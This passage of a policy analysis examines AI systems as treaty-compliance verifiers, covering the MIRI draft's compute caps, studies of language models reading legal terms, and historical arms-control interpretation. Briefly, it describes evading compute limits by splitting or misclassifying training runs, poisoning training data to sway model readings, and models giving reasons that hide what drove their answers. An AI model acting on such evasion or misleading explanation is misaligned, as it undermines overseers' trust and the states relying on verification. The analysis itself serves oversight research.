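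The administration argued that Article V covered only the technology of 1972, because the treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" missiles, launchers and radars. It said newer technology fell under Agreed Statement D alone, which restricted deployment but not testing. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* added that since the drafters had anticipated advanced systems, they must have meant to permit their development. That doesn't follow, because negotiators who anticipate a technology may equally well want to control it. Under the older reading, Article V covered space-based systems of every kind, and Agreed Statement D limited the only new systems the article did not ban, those at fixed sites on land.

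Supporters called their view the broad interpretation, though it read the treaty's prohibitions narrowly. The Soviet Union rejected it. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said that the programme would follow the older reading, although the administration still held that the new one was legally correct. Senate opponents, led by Sam Nunn, objected that senators had approved the treaty on the basis of the older reading. Congress restricted funds for tests that relied on the new one, and the Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

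### Who filled the gaps, and what provoked resistance

Technical staff, whether in an inspectorate or a national agency, mostly decided questions of method on their own. They chose seismic equations, decided which information about a country to use, and described Iran's conduct as "inconsistent with" its obligations. These choices could matter as much as a formal interpretation. An allowance for geology determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating, and the state-level concept affects where inspectors go. Governments generally kept the decisions that would openly create a power or label a state. They voted on attribution and nerve-acting aerosols and settled the radar question by agreement, and under the IAEA's statute only the Board of Governors can find non-compliance. The decision on completeness was shared, because the secretariat proposed the reading and the Board let it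 stand without resolving the objections.

The dispute over the state-level concept lasted two years and was more bitter than the one over checking for undeclared material, even though the earlier change was bigger and the state-level concept mostly reorganised the work. One plausible reason is that extending tailored inspections to every state meant that governments with worse relations with the West could expect closer scrutiny, based on evidence that their rivals might have supplied. The earlier users of these inspections had already satisfied the agency and could expect fewer visits. Another possible reason is that the secretariat seemed to be deciding by itself, although Russia's wider quarrel with the West makes it hard to know how much that mattered.

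Asking states first did not guarantee acceptance. Russia opposed the attribution vote and the aerosol vote, and lost both. But the votes gave the secretariat a mandate it could cite, and objectors had to contest a recorded decision of the parties. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so its negotiators could not settle questions by majority vote, and the 1978 statement took years. When the United States tried to reinterpret the treaty alone in 1985, it could not persuade even its own Senate.

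## Where does an AI verifier make interpretive choices?

When American seismologists chose an equation for Soviet nuclear tests, other seismologists could see it and argue about it in print. An AI verifier would involve many more such choices, and its builders would make most of them before it examined any state's conduct. The evidence comes from how engineers build AI systems today, an experiment in turning a statute into software, and proposals for verifying future AI agreements.

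Those proposals give AI several jobs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a mutually trusted AI system that would test another country's models without revealing their secrets, and software that would infer from the behaviour of computer chips whether someone is using them to train a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that AI agents could examine a country's models, data and code inside secured computers that release only the result. The builders would go through roughly the same stages for any of these jobs.

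| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who would probably decide | Would states see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a term | Which measurable quantity stands in for the treaty's words | Engineers, with lawyers if states insist | Yes, if they negotiate the specification |
| Training examples | Which past or invented cases count as violations | Annotators, or another AI model | At best a sample |
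| Instructions | How to treat doubt, and what to do when the text runs out | The verifier's operator | Yes, if the operator publishes them |
| Sources | Which documents bear on the meaning | The operator, and the developer who chose the training data | The list of documents, but little of the training data |
| Cut-off | How much suspicion justifies a flag | Engineers or the inspectorate | The number, but not its effects |
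| Wording | Whether to report a "violation", an "anomaly" or something milder | The model, within a template | Yes, but perhaps not the reading behind it |

### Turning words into measurements

Baker and colleagues list rules that states might want and suggest how to express each one as a property of models, data or code. For example, a restriction on frontier models "specialized for military purposes" might become a limit on weapons data in training. Inspectors could measure that, but it is a different rule. It might prohibit a model trained on published military history but allow one that plans supply convoys. They treat writing good technical rules as an unsolved problem and concentrate on checking compliance with whatever rules states choose.

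Putting lawyers on the team does not ensure that a program applies the law correctly. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) asked fifteen teams to turn a passage of US bankruptcy law into a program that advises debtors. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The passage covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. One person can owe all three, so a correct program has to check each separately. Although this part of the law was clear, only two programs got it right, one from each kind of team.

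The passage also uses a vague term, allowing bankruptcy to cancel student loans only if repaying them would impose "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams passed the phrase on to the user as a question. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left out the exception, so that nobody could qualify. The mixed teams all recognised the term as vague, and most looked up the tests that courts apply. Five of the six then adopted strict versions of those tests because the law students thought computers were best at applying clear rules, so their programs made the law stricter although Congress had not. The sixth left the question to an outside lawyer.

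The participants were students working on a short exercise, and none of them recognised the errors in their programs. In the mixed teams, such errors could survive because the law student usually drew up an outline or flowchart, and the programmer treated it as authoritative, sometimes even over the law student's later corrections. A technical annex could gain the same authority over the treaty it was supposed to explain.

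These teams wrote conventional software, which has to break a standard down into questions with definite answers. A language model can apply "undue hardship" directly to the circumstances, so its builders have less reason to prefer strict rules. Its threshold for what counts as undue will still come from its examples, its instructions or whatever it absorbed in training. States would find any of these harder to inspect than a flowchart.

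### A model trained in two steps

A numerical limit ought to avoid most of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. They observe that numerical caps are common in international agreements and prevent disputes over qualitative wording. Their draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros), and any post-training run above 10²³. Post-training is further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning it on specialised data. The draft has no AI verifier, but it is detailed enough to show what one would have to decide.

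Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 8 × 10²³ operations, then fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²³, and everyone accepts these measurements. Whether the laboratory has broken the rules depends on whether a verifier adds the two amounts, and on whether the post-training cap covers new models or only models that predate the agreement.

| | The cap covers all models | The cap covers only older models |
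|---|---|---|
| **Add the runs together** | Breaks both bans | Breaks the 10²⁴ ban |
| **Count each run separately** | Breaks the 10²³ cap | Breaks neither ban |

The definitions in Article II favour counting pre-training (the initial training) and each later stage of training as separate runs. The article defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and lists both pre-training and fine-tuning as examples. It defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training".

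The same definitions favour applying the cap to new models, because the laboratory's fine-tuning certainly came after its pre-training. Another sentence classes any training of an AI that predates the agreement as post-training, but it begins with "In addition", so it widens the category. The definition of the cap mentions older models only after "e.g.", which normally introduces an example.

Article IV, which contains the bans, repeats the two thresholds and has no rule about adding runs. The drafters' notes support the opposite reading on both questions. In the notes on Article IV, the drafters explain that the cap "is meant to apply" to AIs created before the agreement. Many of those models already exceed 10²⁴ operations and anyone can download them, so the drafters wanted at least to prevent large modifications. The notes on Article II describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations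 used to train an AI", which suggests that runs should be added together.

A verifier that follows the definitions on both questions finds a violation of the cap, and one that follows the notes on both finds a violation of the 10²⁴ limit. The verifier clears the laboratory only if it follows the definitions in treating the runs as separate and the notes in reading the cap narrowly. A lawyer for the accused state would argue for that combination, and the draft does not rule it out.

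A violation is probably the better reading. If runs count separately and the cap does not cover new models, a laboratory could train the same new model repeatedly, as long as each run stayed below 10²⁴ operations, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. A verifier that relied on the literal text instead of this purpose would reach the same result for a different reason. The difference would matter if the fine-tuning had used only 1.5 × 10²³ operations. The total would then be 9.5 × 10²³, and only the verifier that applied the cap to new models would object.

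Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² operations in advance, so they would probably face the question before the fine-tuning started. They would still have to answer it, and if they approved each run on its own figures, they would be answering it without noticing.

Legislators have already met a version of this problem. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer who keeps a model under a legal threshold and then enlarges its abilities by heavy fine-tuning. They compare three laws:

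- The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its preamble includes fine-tuning before deployment. By that rule the laboratory's two runs add up.
- President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked in January 2025, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.
- California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already over the threshold. By that rule the laboratory's model would escape.

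Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it uses more than 15 per cent of the computation used in the original training. They calculate that about 14.4 per cent more computation is enough for a statistically significant improvement in a model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent. The laboratory in the example used 50 per cent, so its fine-tuning would count. Their rule is sensible, but a verifier that applied it to the MIRI draft would be adding a test the draft does not contain.

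The measuring software also involves a choice about how to classify chip activity. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a training program then adjusts the model based on how well the attempts went. Generating the attempts is inference, which means running the model without changing it. Baker and colleagues warn that sorting chip activity into training and inference is too coarse for most rules, partly because inference may produce a growing share of the data used in training.

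Suppose the laboratory's 4 × 10²³ operations consisted of 3.2 × 10²³ for generating attempts and 0.8 × 10²³ for adjusting the model. Software that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 8.8 × 10²³, including 0.8 × 10²³ for post-training. The laboratory would be within both limits on every reading in the table. This count is probably wrong, because the draft lists reinforcement learning as a whole among its training runs. But an engineer could easily choose to leave out the attempts while configuring the software, and the lawyers would see only the totals.

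The draft does address one such problem. Computers can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a laboratory might choose the level that gives the lowest count. The draft requires the higher of two specified counts. States can settle a choice like this in the text if they anticipate it.

### Examples and instructions

Some obligations in the draft have no numerical threshold. Article VIII, for example, restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop general-purpose AI systems approaching superintelligence. Engineers could train an AI verifier to recognise such research on thousands of past papers, each labelled as restricted or permitted, and the people labelling them would be deciding what "dramatically" means.

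When annotators label papers to train the verifier, their labels act as an unwritten definition of restricted research. Some papers would be easy to label. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. But they also cite an average improvement of about a factor of three every year, and much of that presumably comes from many modest advances. If the annotators mark all of these as permitted, the verifier will learn to let through much of the progress the drafters wanted to stop. If they mark them all as restricted, it will flag a large part of ordinary computer science.

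Under the draft, a division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, would clarify these categories. Those representatives could label a few hundred papers themselves, but a developer who needed a hundred thousand labels would probably use contractors or another AI model and have the representatives check a sample. Rare or difficult cases are the most likely to be missing from a sample, and the system would then handle them by analogy with the examples it had seen.

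Instructions are much easier to inspect. A written instruction to "add all training of the same model" would answer one question in the fine-tuning case, and every government could read it. An instruction to "apply the ordinary meaning of the text" would leave that question to the model, even though it sounds neutral. Instructions that seem procedural matter too, since "report any possible breach" and "report only clear breaches" differ in whether the state being verified gets the benefit of the doubt.

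Scher and Thiergart expect that, after a few years of research, developers could make current AI systems follow agreed principles, such as obeying treaties, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems. States that agreed on a verifier's instructions would therefore still need to test whether it followed them.

States also have a reason to keep some instructions secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can cheat more easily if it knows the tests. In one of their designs, both sides examine the program that runs on the secured computer, but the inspecting side can keep its test questions hidden. States could still see how the verifier reads the treaty. For example, they could publish the rule for adding training runs together and conceal which laboratories or pieces of code the system will check.

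### What the system may read

The choice of documents alone could decide the fine-tuning case. A verifier given only the articles would probably apply the cap to new models, but one that also had the drafters' notes would have good reason not to. Under the Vienna rules, someone would have to decide that "e.g." is ambiguous before the notes could change the outcome. A system that searches a folder of documents for relevant passages would skip that step and treat the notes and the articles alike.

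Other texts by the same organisation would complicate the interpretation. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists post-training above 10²³ among the prohibited activities, with no exception for new models. *Article II* of a companion treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines training runs and post-training in the same words but without thresholds. An informal summary should carry little legal weight, but a language model may well have been trained on it.

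A document left out of the folder may still be in the model's training data. A verifier might have learned from European law that training computation is "cumulative" and apply that idea to a treaty that never uses the word. Two teams in the bankruptcy experiment made a similar mistake when they took "undue hardship" from disability law. The researchers could trace the source because they had recorded the teams' screens, but when a model draws on its training, there may be no search to trace.

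### Where to put the cut-off

Many AI classifiers produce a score, and their operators choose the score at which the system raises a flag. As an invented example, suppose a verifier carries out 50,000 checks, of which 20 involve real violations. How reliably models can read disputed terms is a separate matter.

| Setting | Violations caught | Violations missed | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
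|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | About 500 | About 4 per cent |
| Cautious | 14 | 6 | About 50 | About 22 per cent |

The sensitive setting wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent activities, but there are so many innocent activities that about 26 of every 27 flags are false. It catches five more violations than the cautious setting but raises 450 more false flags, or 90 for each extra violation.

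No technical fact determines whether that trade-off is acceptable. The MIRI drafters believe that a single secret project to build superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would probably accept it. Parties to a treaty about late paperwork would not. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might consider 90 per cent confidence in a state's compliance sufficient. That seems more than enough for paperwork, but for the MIRI draft it would mean tolerating a one in ten chance of a forbidden project.

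So far this is a choice about the standard of proof, which treaties often leave open. The cut-off can also change what a term covers. Suppose the verifier scores the fine-tuning case 0.5 because the definitions and the notes conflict, although the facts are certain. It scores another case 0.5 because a power meter failed, although the law is clear. A cut-off of 0.4 flags both. Raising it to 0.6 drops both, and in the fine-tuning case that has the same effect as adopting the narrow reading of the cap, even if the engineer who raised the cut-off wanted only to reduce the inspectors' workload.

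States could reduce this problem by asking for separate scores, one for the facts and one for the treaty's meaning. They would also need to see the results on test cases, because a government cannot tell from a score such as 0.6 which of its activities the verifier will flag. Some countries would also receive more false flags than others. If errors were proportional to checks, a country with 40 per cent of the world's monitored data centres would receive about 200 of the 500 false flags.

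### Wording the finding

Under the MIRI draft, a violation could lead to extra monitoring, sanctions, the surrender of hardware or, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. It would also create a presumption that unauthorised training above the draft's limits was aimed at superintelligence. Whether an AI verifier reports a "violation" or an "anomaly" could therefore matter a great deal, even if governments made the final decision.

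To protect trade and military secrets, Baker and colleagues propose that compliance tests release as little as a yes or a no. In the fine-tuning case, a "no" would not reveal whether the verifier had added the runs together or applied the cap to a new model, so the accused state could not challenge that interpretation. The tests could release more, but Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output might leak algorithms or some of the training data.

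However, the legal reading is not itself a secret. The two disputed questions have four combinations of answers, so two extra bits would identify the one the verifier used. A template that offers only "compliant" and "non-compliant" forces the model to choose a reading. A better template would also allow a conditional finding. For example, it could report that the laboratory used 8 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations in two runs, which breaks the agreement if runs are counted together or if the cap covers new models, and otherwise does not.

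### When the finding is ambiguous

Baker and colleagues propose five responses to inconclusive evidence, in rising order of severity.

1. The verifier asks the state for clarification. They note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful for this.
2. It carries out a focused investigation of the doubtful facility, organisation or group of employees, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more staff. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant re-establish its physical inventory, which is slow and costly. The expense also gives states a reason to keep good records.
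3. It uses more intrusive methods. The tests might release more information, or more people might gain access to the state's declarations, starting with its own employees. In the extreme, inspectors would read the code themselves and confidentiality would be lost.
4. It demands a precautionary pause, in which some or all of the state's AI computers stay off during the investigation. This would stop any continuing violation on those machines but could be very expensive.
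5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter a state from combining many ambiguous breaches into a serious one.

This sequence is reasonable when the facts are in doubt, which is what Baker and colleagues had in mind. Their examples of ambiguity are suggestive reports from whistleblowers and technical anomalies that might have an innocent explanation. It works poorly when the meaning is in doubt, because inspecting the laboratory would not show whether the post-training cap covers new models. A pause would leave the computers idle while governments argued, and a partial penalty would punish a state for the drafters' unclear wording. Of the five steps, only a request for clarification could help, and only if it went to all the parties, not just the accused state.

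A verifier therefore has to identify which kind of doubt it faces before anyone chooses a response. A single score or a yes-or-no answer would hide the difference and probably lead to an expensive investigation into facts that nobody disputes.

Under the MIRI draft's procedure for "ambiguous situations", a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The complaining state can then take an unresolved dispute to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because AI develops quickly and they wanted states to wait for a ruling before taking drastic action. Five days may be enough to produce training records, but agreeing on what a term means can take much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union took years to agree on what testing a radar "in an ABM mode" meant.

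## How reliably do language models read disputed legal terms?

A language model could produce a reading of the post-training cap in the MIRI draft within seconds. For states to rely on that reading, the model would need to agree with competent human readers wherever those readers agree with one another, give the same answer when a question is reworded or repeated, and report when a text is open to more than one reading. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that answered "violation" to every question would be consistent, but states could not rely on its readings.

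Researchers have measured agreement and consistency in language models' readings, mostly on contracts, insurance policies and court cases. They have done little work on treaties, and have hardly measured whether models flag a text as open to more than one reading.

### Agreement with human readers

Some American judges have already consulted language models about disputed words. In a 2024 insurance case, the question was whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his policy. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily meant. He reasoned that models learn from so much everyday writing that they can predict how ordinary people use words.

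*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning on 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages a GPS unit inside a car, and the policy covers "car accessories". More than 1,300 American English speakers had judged the same disputes for an earlier study, with about 30 people judging each one. The researchers compared their answers with those of 15 models, from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to GPT-4, from 2023.

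GPT-4 came closest to the human readers. Its leaning towards "covered" or "not covered" accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in human opinion (R² = 0.60). It predicted the majority's answer in 83 per cent of the disputes, compared with 61 per cent for answering "covered" every time. The 83 per cent is a generous estimate, because the researchers used the human answers to set the point at which GPT-4's leaning counted as "covered".

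One of GPT-4's errors involved a policy covering damage by a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". In the test case, a sculptor's bathtub cracks while full of paint, and the paint ruins the walls. Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover. The question had drawn attention to the words "internal source", which describe a bathtub, but most people presumably noticed that paint is not water. If an inspectorate asked a model about one disputed phrase, the model could miss a treaty's other conditions in the same way.

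We can check a model's reading of these disputed terms only against other people's opinions. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that this problem is general, and that no experiment can show a model's reading to be legally correct because nobody has independent access to the correct meaning. They call such readings "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive facade with nothing behind it.

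*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested readers' interpretations of contracts against known answers. The researchers took real signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one that settled what would happen if some event occurred. They then described a situation that would have triggered the term and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay people succeeded about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers reached 59 per cent, and language models reached 88 per cent. The models continued to recover hidden terms when the researchers extended the test to 119 recent contracts of various types.

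This is the best evidence that a model can fill a gap as the parties would have filled it. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other clauses to point the opposite way, the models' predictions changed to match, so the models were not just repeating standard terms. But the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When the parties had chosen something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, which was still better than any human group.

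Arbel and Hoffman mention treaties as a possible extension of their method. The 60 per cent figure is probably the better guide to treaties, since a model can learn from a vast number of commercial contracts but only a few arms control treaties, many of which use terms found nowhere else. The method also assumes that the parties agreed on something. Arbel and Hoffman limit their claim to cases where the parties did not deliberately disagree, which excludes compromises such as the "law enforcement" exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

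### A test on treaty law

Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, ran one of the few tests of language models on a treaty obligation, the right to water. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does not list water. The UN committee that monitors the covenant filled this gap in 2002, concluding that the covenant's list was not exhaustive, partly because the word "including" introduces it.

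In one of their scenarios, the residents of an informal settlement depend on standpipes that are often dry, while the government favours industrial projects in its budget. In May 2026 the researchers asked four models to identify the type of failure or breached obligation (in two versions), choose the applicable rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

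| Model | Identify the breach, version 1 | Identify the breach, version 2 | Choose the rule | Rank the rules | Propose remedies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54 | 71 | 77 | 24 | 63 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 68 | 72 | 23 | 55 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 | 60 | 77 | 18 | 52 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 39 | 52 | 49 | 3 | 53 | 34 |

A verifier's main task would be to identify breaches, and the best model did so about half the time on one version of the question. The ranking scores look worse than they are because the marking was strict. Models had to rank five rules, and an answer failed if it put more than one pair in the wrong order. A random order would have passed about 4 per cent of the time.

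This was a small pilot, and the answer key is uncertain. Two people rated 40 of the proposed remedies and agreed on which were good enough barely more often than chance. Three of the scenarios received no expert ratings. A score near 55 per cent may therefore reflect questions with uncertain answers as well as weak models.

### Writing a judgment

A verifier might also have to write a reasoned ruling. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. The researchers gave the models a searchable library of Polish procurement law.

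The models did well on the knowledge questions, but all of them failed the written judgment. Faults in the judgments included invented material, wrong citations and weak arguments. The failure surprised the researchers because the models' results on five past exams had looked satisfactory. The researchers also had a language model grade the answers, and its marks often differed from the official committee's. This weakens the case for having a second model check an AI verifier's rulings.

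### Rewording and repeating the question

Purushothama and colleagues also worded the question about each insurance dispute in nine ways that should have led to the same judgment. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the customer was covered or not covered, invited the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and reversed the order of two options. The 15 models and 138 disputes made 2,070 pairs, and the model gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only nine of them.

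Some of those wordings are hard for people too, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4 was much steadier than the smaller models, and gave the same judgment under at least eight wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. At the other extreme, asking a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama whether it agreed that the customer was "not covered", instead of "covered", changed the share of disputes it resolved in the customer's favour by 46 percentage points.

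For a verifier, the equivalent would be asking whether a state "complied" with a treaty or "violated" it. Anyone with a stake in the outcome could try different wordings until the model gave the answer they wanted, which the researchers call "prompt shopping". States could prevent this by fixing the wording in advance, but an equally reasonable wording might have produced a different finding.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5, for biases known from human judges. One was the halo effect, in which prestige makes a person seem more credible or better behaved. The models showed less of this bias than people do, which would be useful in a body that had to judge both powerful and weak states. But they had a stronger tendency than people to see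 victims as morally better. Results differed between models and between runs of the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

The choice of model also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the votes of 16 US Supreme Court justices with those of 40 models asked to play a justice, across 1,749 cases. Some models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, fell near the political centre, while several small ones were to the left of Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the court's most liberal members. Supreme Court cases are far more partisan than a chemical declaration, but governments choosing a model for a verifier would still want to know whether it has a similar lean on the questions that divide them.

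### Models compared with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case based on a real one at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, but sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

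Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, participants had to decide which state's law applied to a case about a passenger injured in a car accident. Some had to apply a firm rule and others a flexible standard. A rule might require the law of the place of the accident, for example, while a standard might require the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The experimenters also varied the place of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time.

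A government that expects hostile treatment from human inspectors might find this attractive. But Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, though they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using discretion it allows. GPT-5 applied the standard as consistently as the rule. When a treaty's terms depend on whether a quantity of anthrax has "no justification" for peaceful purposes, there may be no single correct result, and a model that always reaches the same one would look more reliable without being so.

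Posner doubts that AI will replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. He said that if a case could go either way, he would want "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about it.

### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) names the problem that Posner's coin illustrates. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces just one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the meaning. The definition covers words with several distinct meanings and words with fuzzy boundaries, but not cases where the context makes one meaning clearly right.

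In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue, so the model's interpretation of the term helped to decide which books children could borrow. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts that when Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", the model described only the sled, although in parts of the United States the word also means a woollen hat. Asking for "the" ordinary meaning invites a single answer, but a treaty body would probably phrase its questions in much the same way.

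People and institutions also routinely settle unclear terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. The model is cheap and always available, so one reading spreads across a huge number of cases. Users tend to treat its polished answer as final but a colleague's opinion as open to discussion. And a decision by a court or an agency usually comes with a procedure, a named author and some means of appeal, which a model's answer lacks.

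A treaty body could supply much of that procedure by publishing reasons and hearing the accused state. This would help less where states had deliberately left the term open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that fixing the meaning of such a term can break up the coalition that depended on its openness. If an AI verifier had settled the meaning of the "law enforcement" exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first year, the losing side might have left. The ruling would also have moved the decision from governments to the people who built and configured the model.

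Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and that many such choices do no harm. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, and neither it nor the main experiments measure how often models settle on one meaning for an open term. Purushothama and colleagues let human participants answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose between "covered" and "not covered". In the test on the right to water, reviewers objected that some scenarios plausibly involved several failures at once, so the researchers asked which failure was *most* present. These were reasonable ways to get scorable answers, but they gave models no way to indicate that the text was open. Recognising such cases well enough to send them back to governments is a different and harder skill than reading clear terms correctly.

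### Frequent views and authoritative ones

The Vienna rules give great weight to an agreement among all the parties and none to a newspaper's summary of the treaty. The international law scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis have pointed out that language models may instead weigh a view by how often it appears in their training data. Training adjusts a model to predict text, so a reading that appears in ten thousand articles affects it more than one that appears in a single official record.

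The Biological Weapons Convention is an easy test. Newspapers often misdescribe it as a ban on use, but specialists have written about its actual wording at length, so a capable model probably describes it correctly. The risk of error is greater for obscure provisions and for readings held by governments whose officials and scholars publish little in English. Some of the convention's official languages have less text on the internet than others, although all have equal legal force.

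The right-to-water test provides some indirect evidence. Its answer key for the ranking task put binding treaty obligations above non-binding guidance, and no model got more than about a quarter of the rankings right. A model that judges legal authority poorly would be expected to score this low. However, the scores do not prove that frequency was the cause, and the strict marking explains part of the result.

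A government could also try to change what models learn by publishing favourable readings of a treaty on many websites, under many names and in several languages, and waiting for developers to collect them. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an event where a speaker cited work by Google researchers showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains or by editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak. No state is known to have done this to win an argument about a treaty, but states have the motive. Russia has already complained that governments might feed the IAEA self-interested information about their rivals.

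Newsom worried that litigants might corrupt training data in this way. Corbo offers some reassurance:

- Models have a cut-off date, after which they learn nothing new, so it would be difficult or impossible to plant material once a dispute has begun.
- The training data are so large that one party's additions would be a tiny part of them.
- A court could put the same question to several models and compare the answers.

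These defences are weaker for a treaty than for a lawsuit. A state knows years in advance which clauses it may want to stretch, and the operator will probably replace the verifier's model from time to time. The size of the training data protects common words like "landscaping" better than a technical phrase that only a few hundred pages discuss. Comparing models helps if their developers collected different data, but most collect much of the same internet text.

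### Reasons that do not explain the answer

States would expect a verifier to justify its findings, ideally by working through the text, context and purpose as a lawyer would. Language models do this fluently, but in his 2026 lecture, Posner warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. Models learn law from what he calls its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and can reproduce that style however they reached an answer.

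In the rewording experiment, reversing the order of two options changed some models' judgments. The order of the options is not a valid legal reason, so a written opinion that left out its influence would be misleading, however well it was argued. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that a model may apply its own value judgements and present the result as neutral, a harm they call "normative smuggling".

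Suppose an AI verifier reports that a laboratory broke the MIRI draft, and cites the drafters' notes on adding training runs together. The accused state might then show that the notes have no legal weight. The verifier should change its finding if it depended on the notes. Otherwise, the verifier may reach the same result and cite something else, and the state would have rebutted an argument that never affected the finding.

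States could check whether the notes influenced a finding without understanding how the model works internally. Arbel and Hoffman's method of changing a contract and seeing whether the prediction changes would work on treaties too. An inspectorate could remove the notes, run the case again and compare the findings. It would need to run each version several times, because answers vary even when the documents stay the same. This would test whether a particular document made a difference, but it could not reveal influences that nobody thought to test.

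Human judges also give reasons that differ from their motives, as Posner's experiments with sympathetic defendants suggest. Judges differ from models partly because they are accountable. A judge who signs an opinion can face questions about it, may face dissent from colleagues, and loses standing if the next opinion contradicts it.

### Human judges, newer models and closed records

Defenders of AI verifiers can reply that human interpreters are no better. The 61 judges in Posner and Saran's study reached the correct result barely half the time, and lawyers recovered hidden contract terms far less often than models did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges on criminal sentences. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

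The sentencing result is weaker evidence than it seems. If judges gave between two and eight years for a crime, with an average of five, a machine that always answered "five" would be closer to the average than nearly all of them without reading the case. It is still fair to compare models with real judges rather than ideal ones. But human errors tend to differ from one judge to the next, and an appeal or a larger panel can correct some of them, while a model that consistently misreads a term will misread it for every state.

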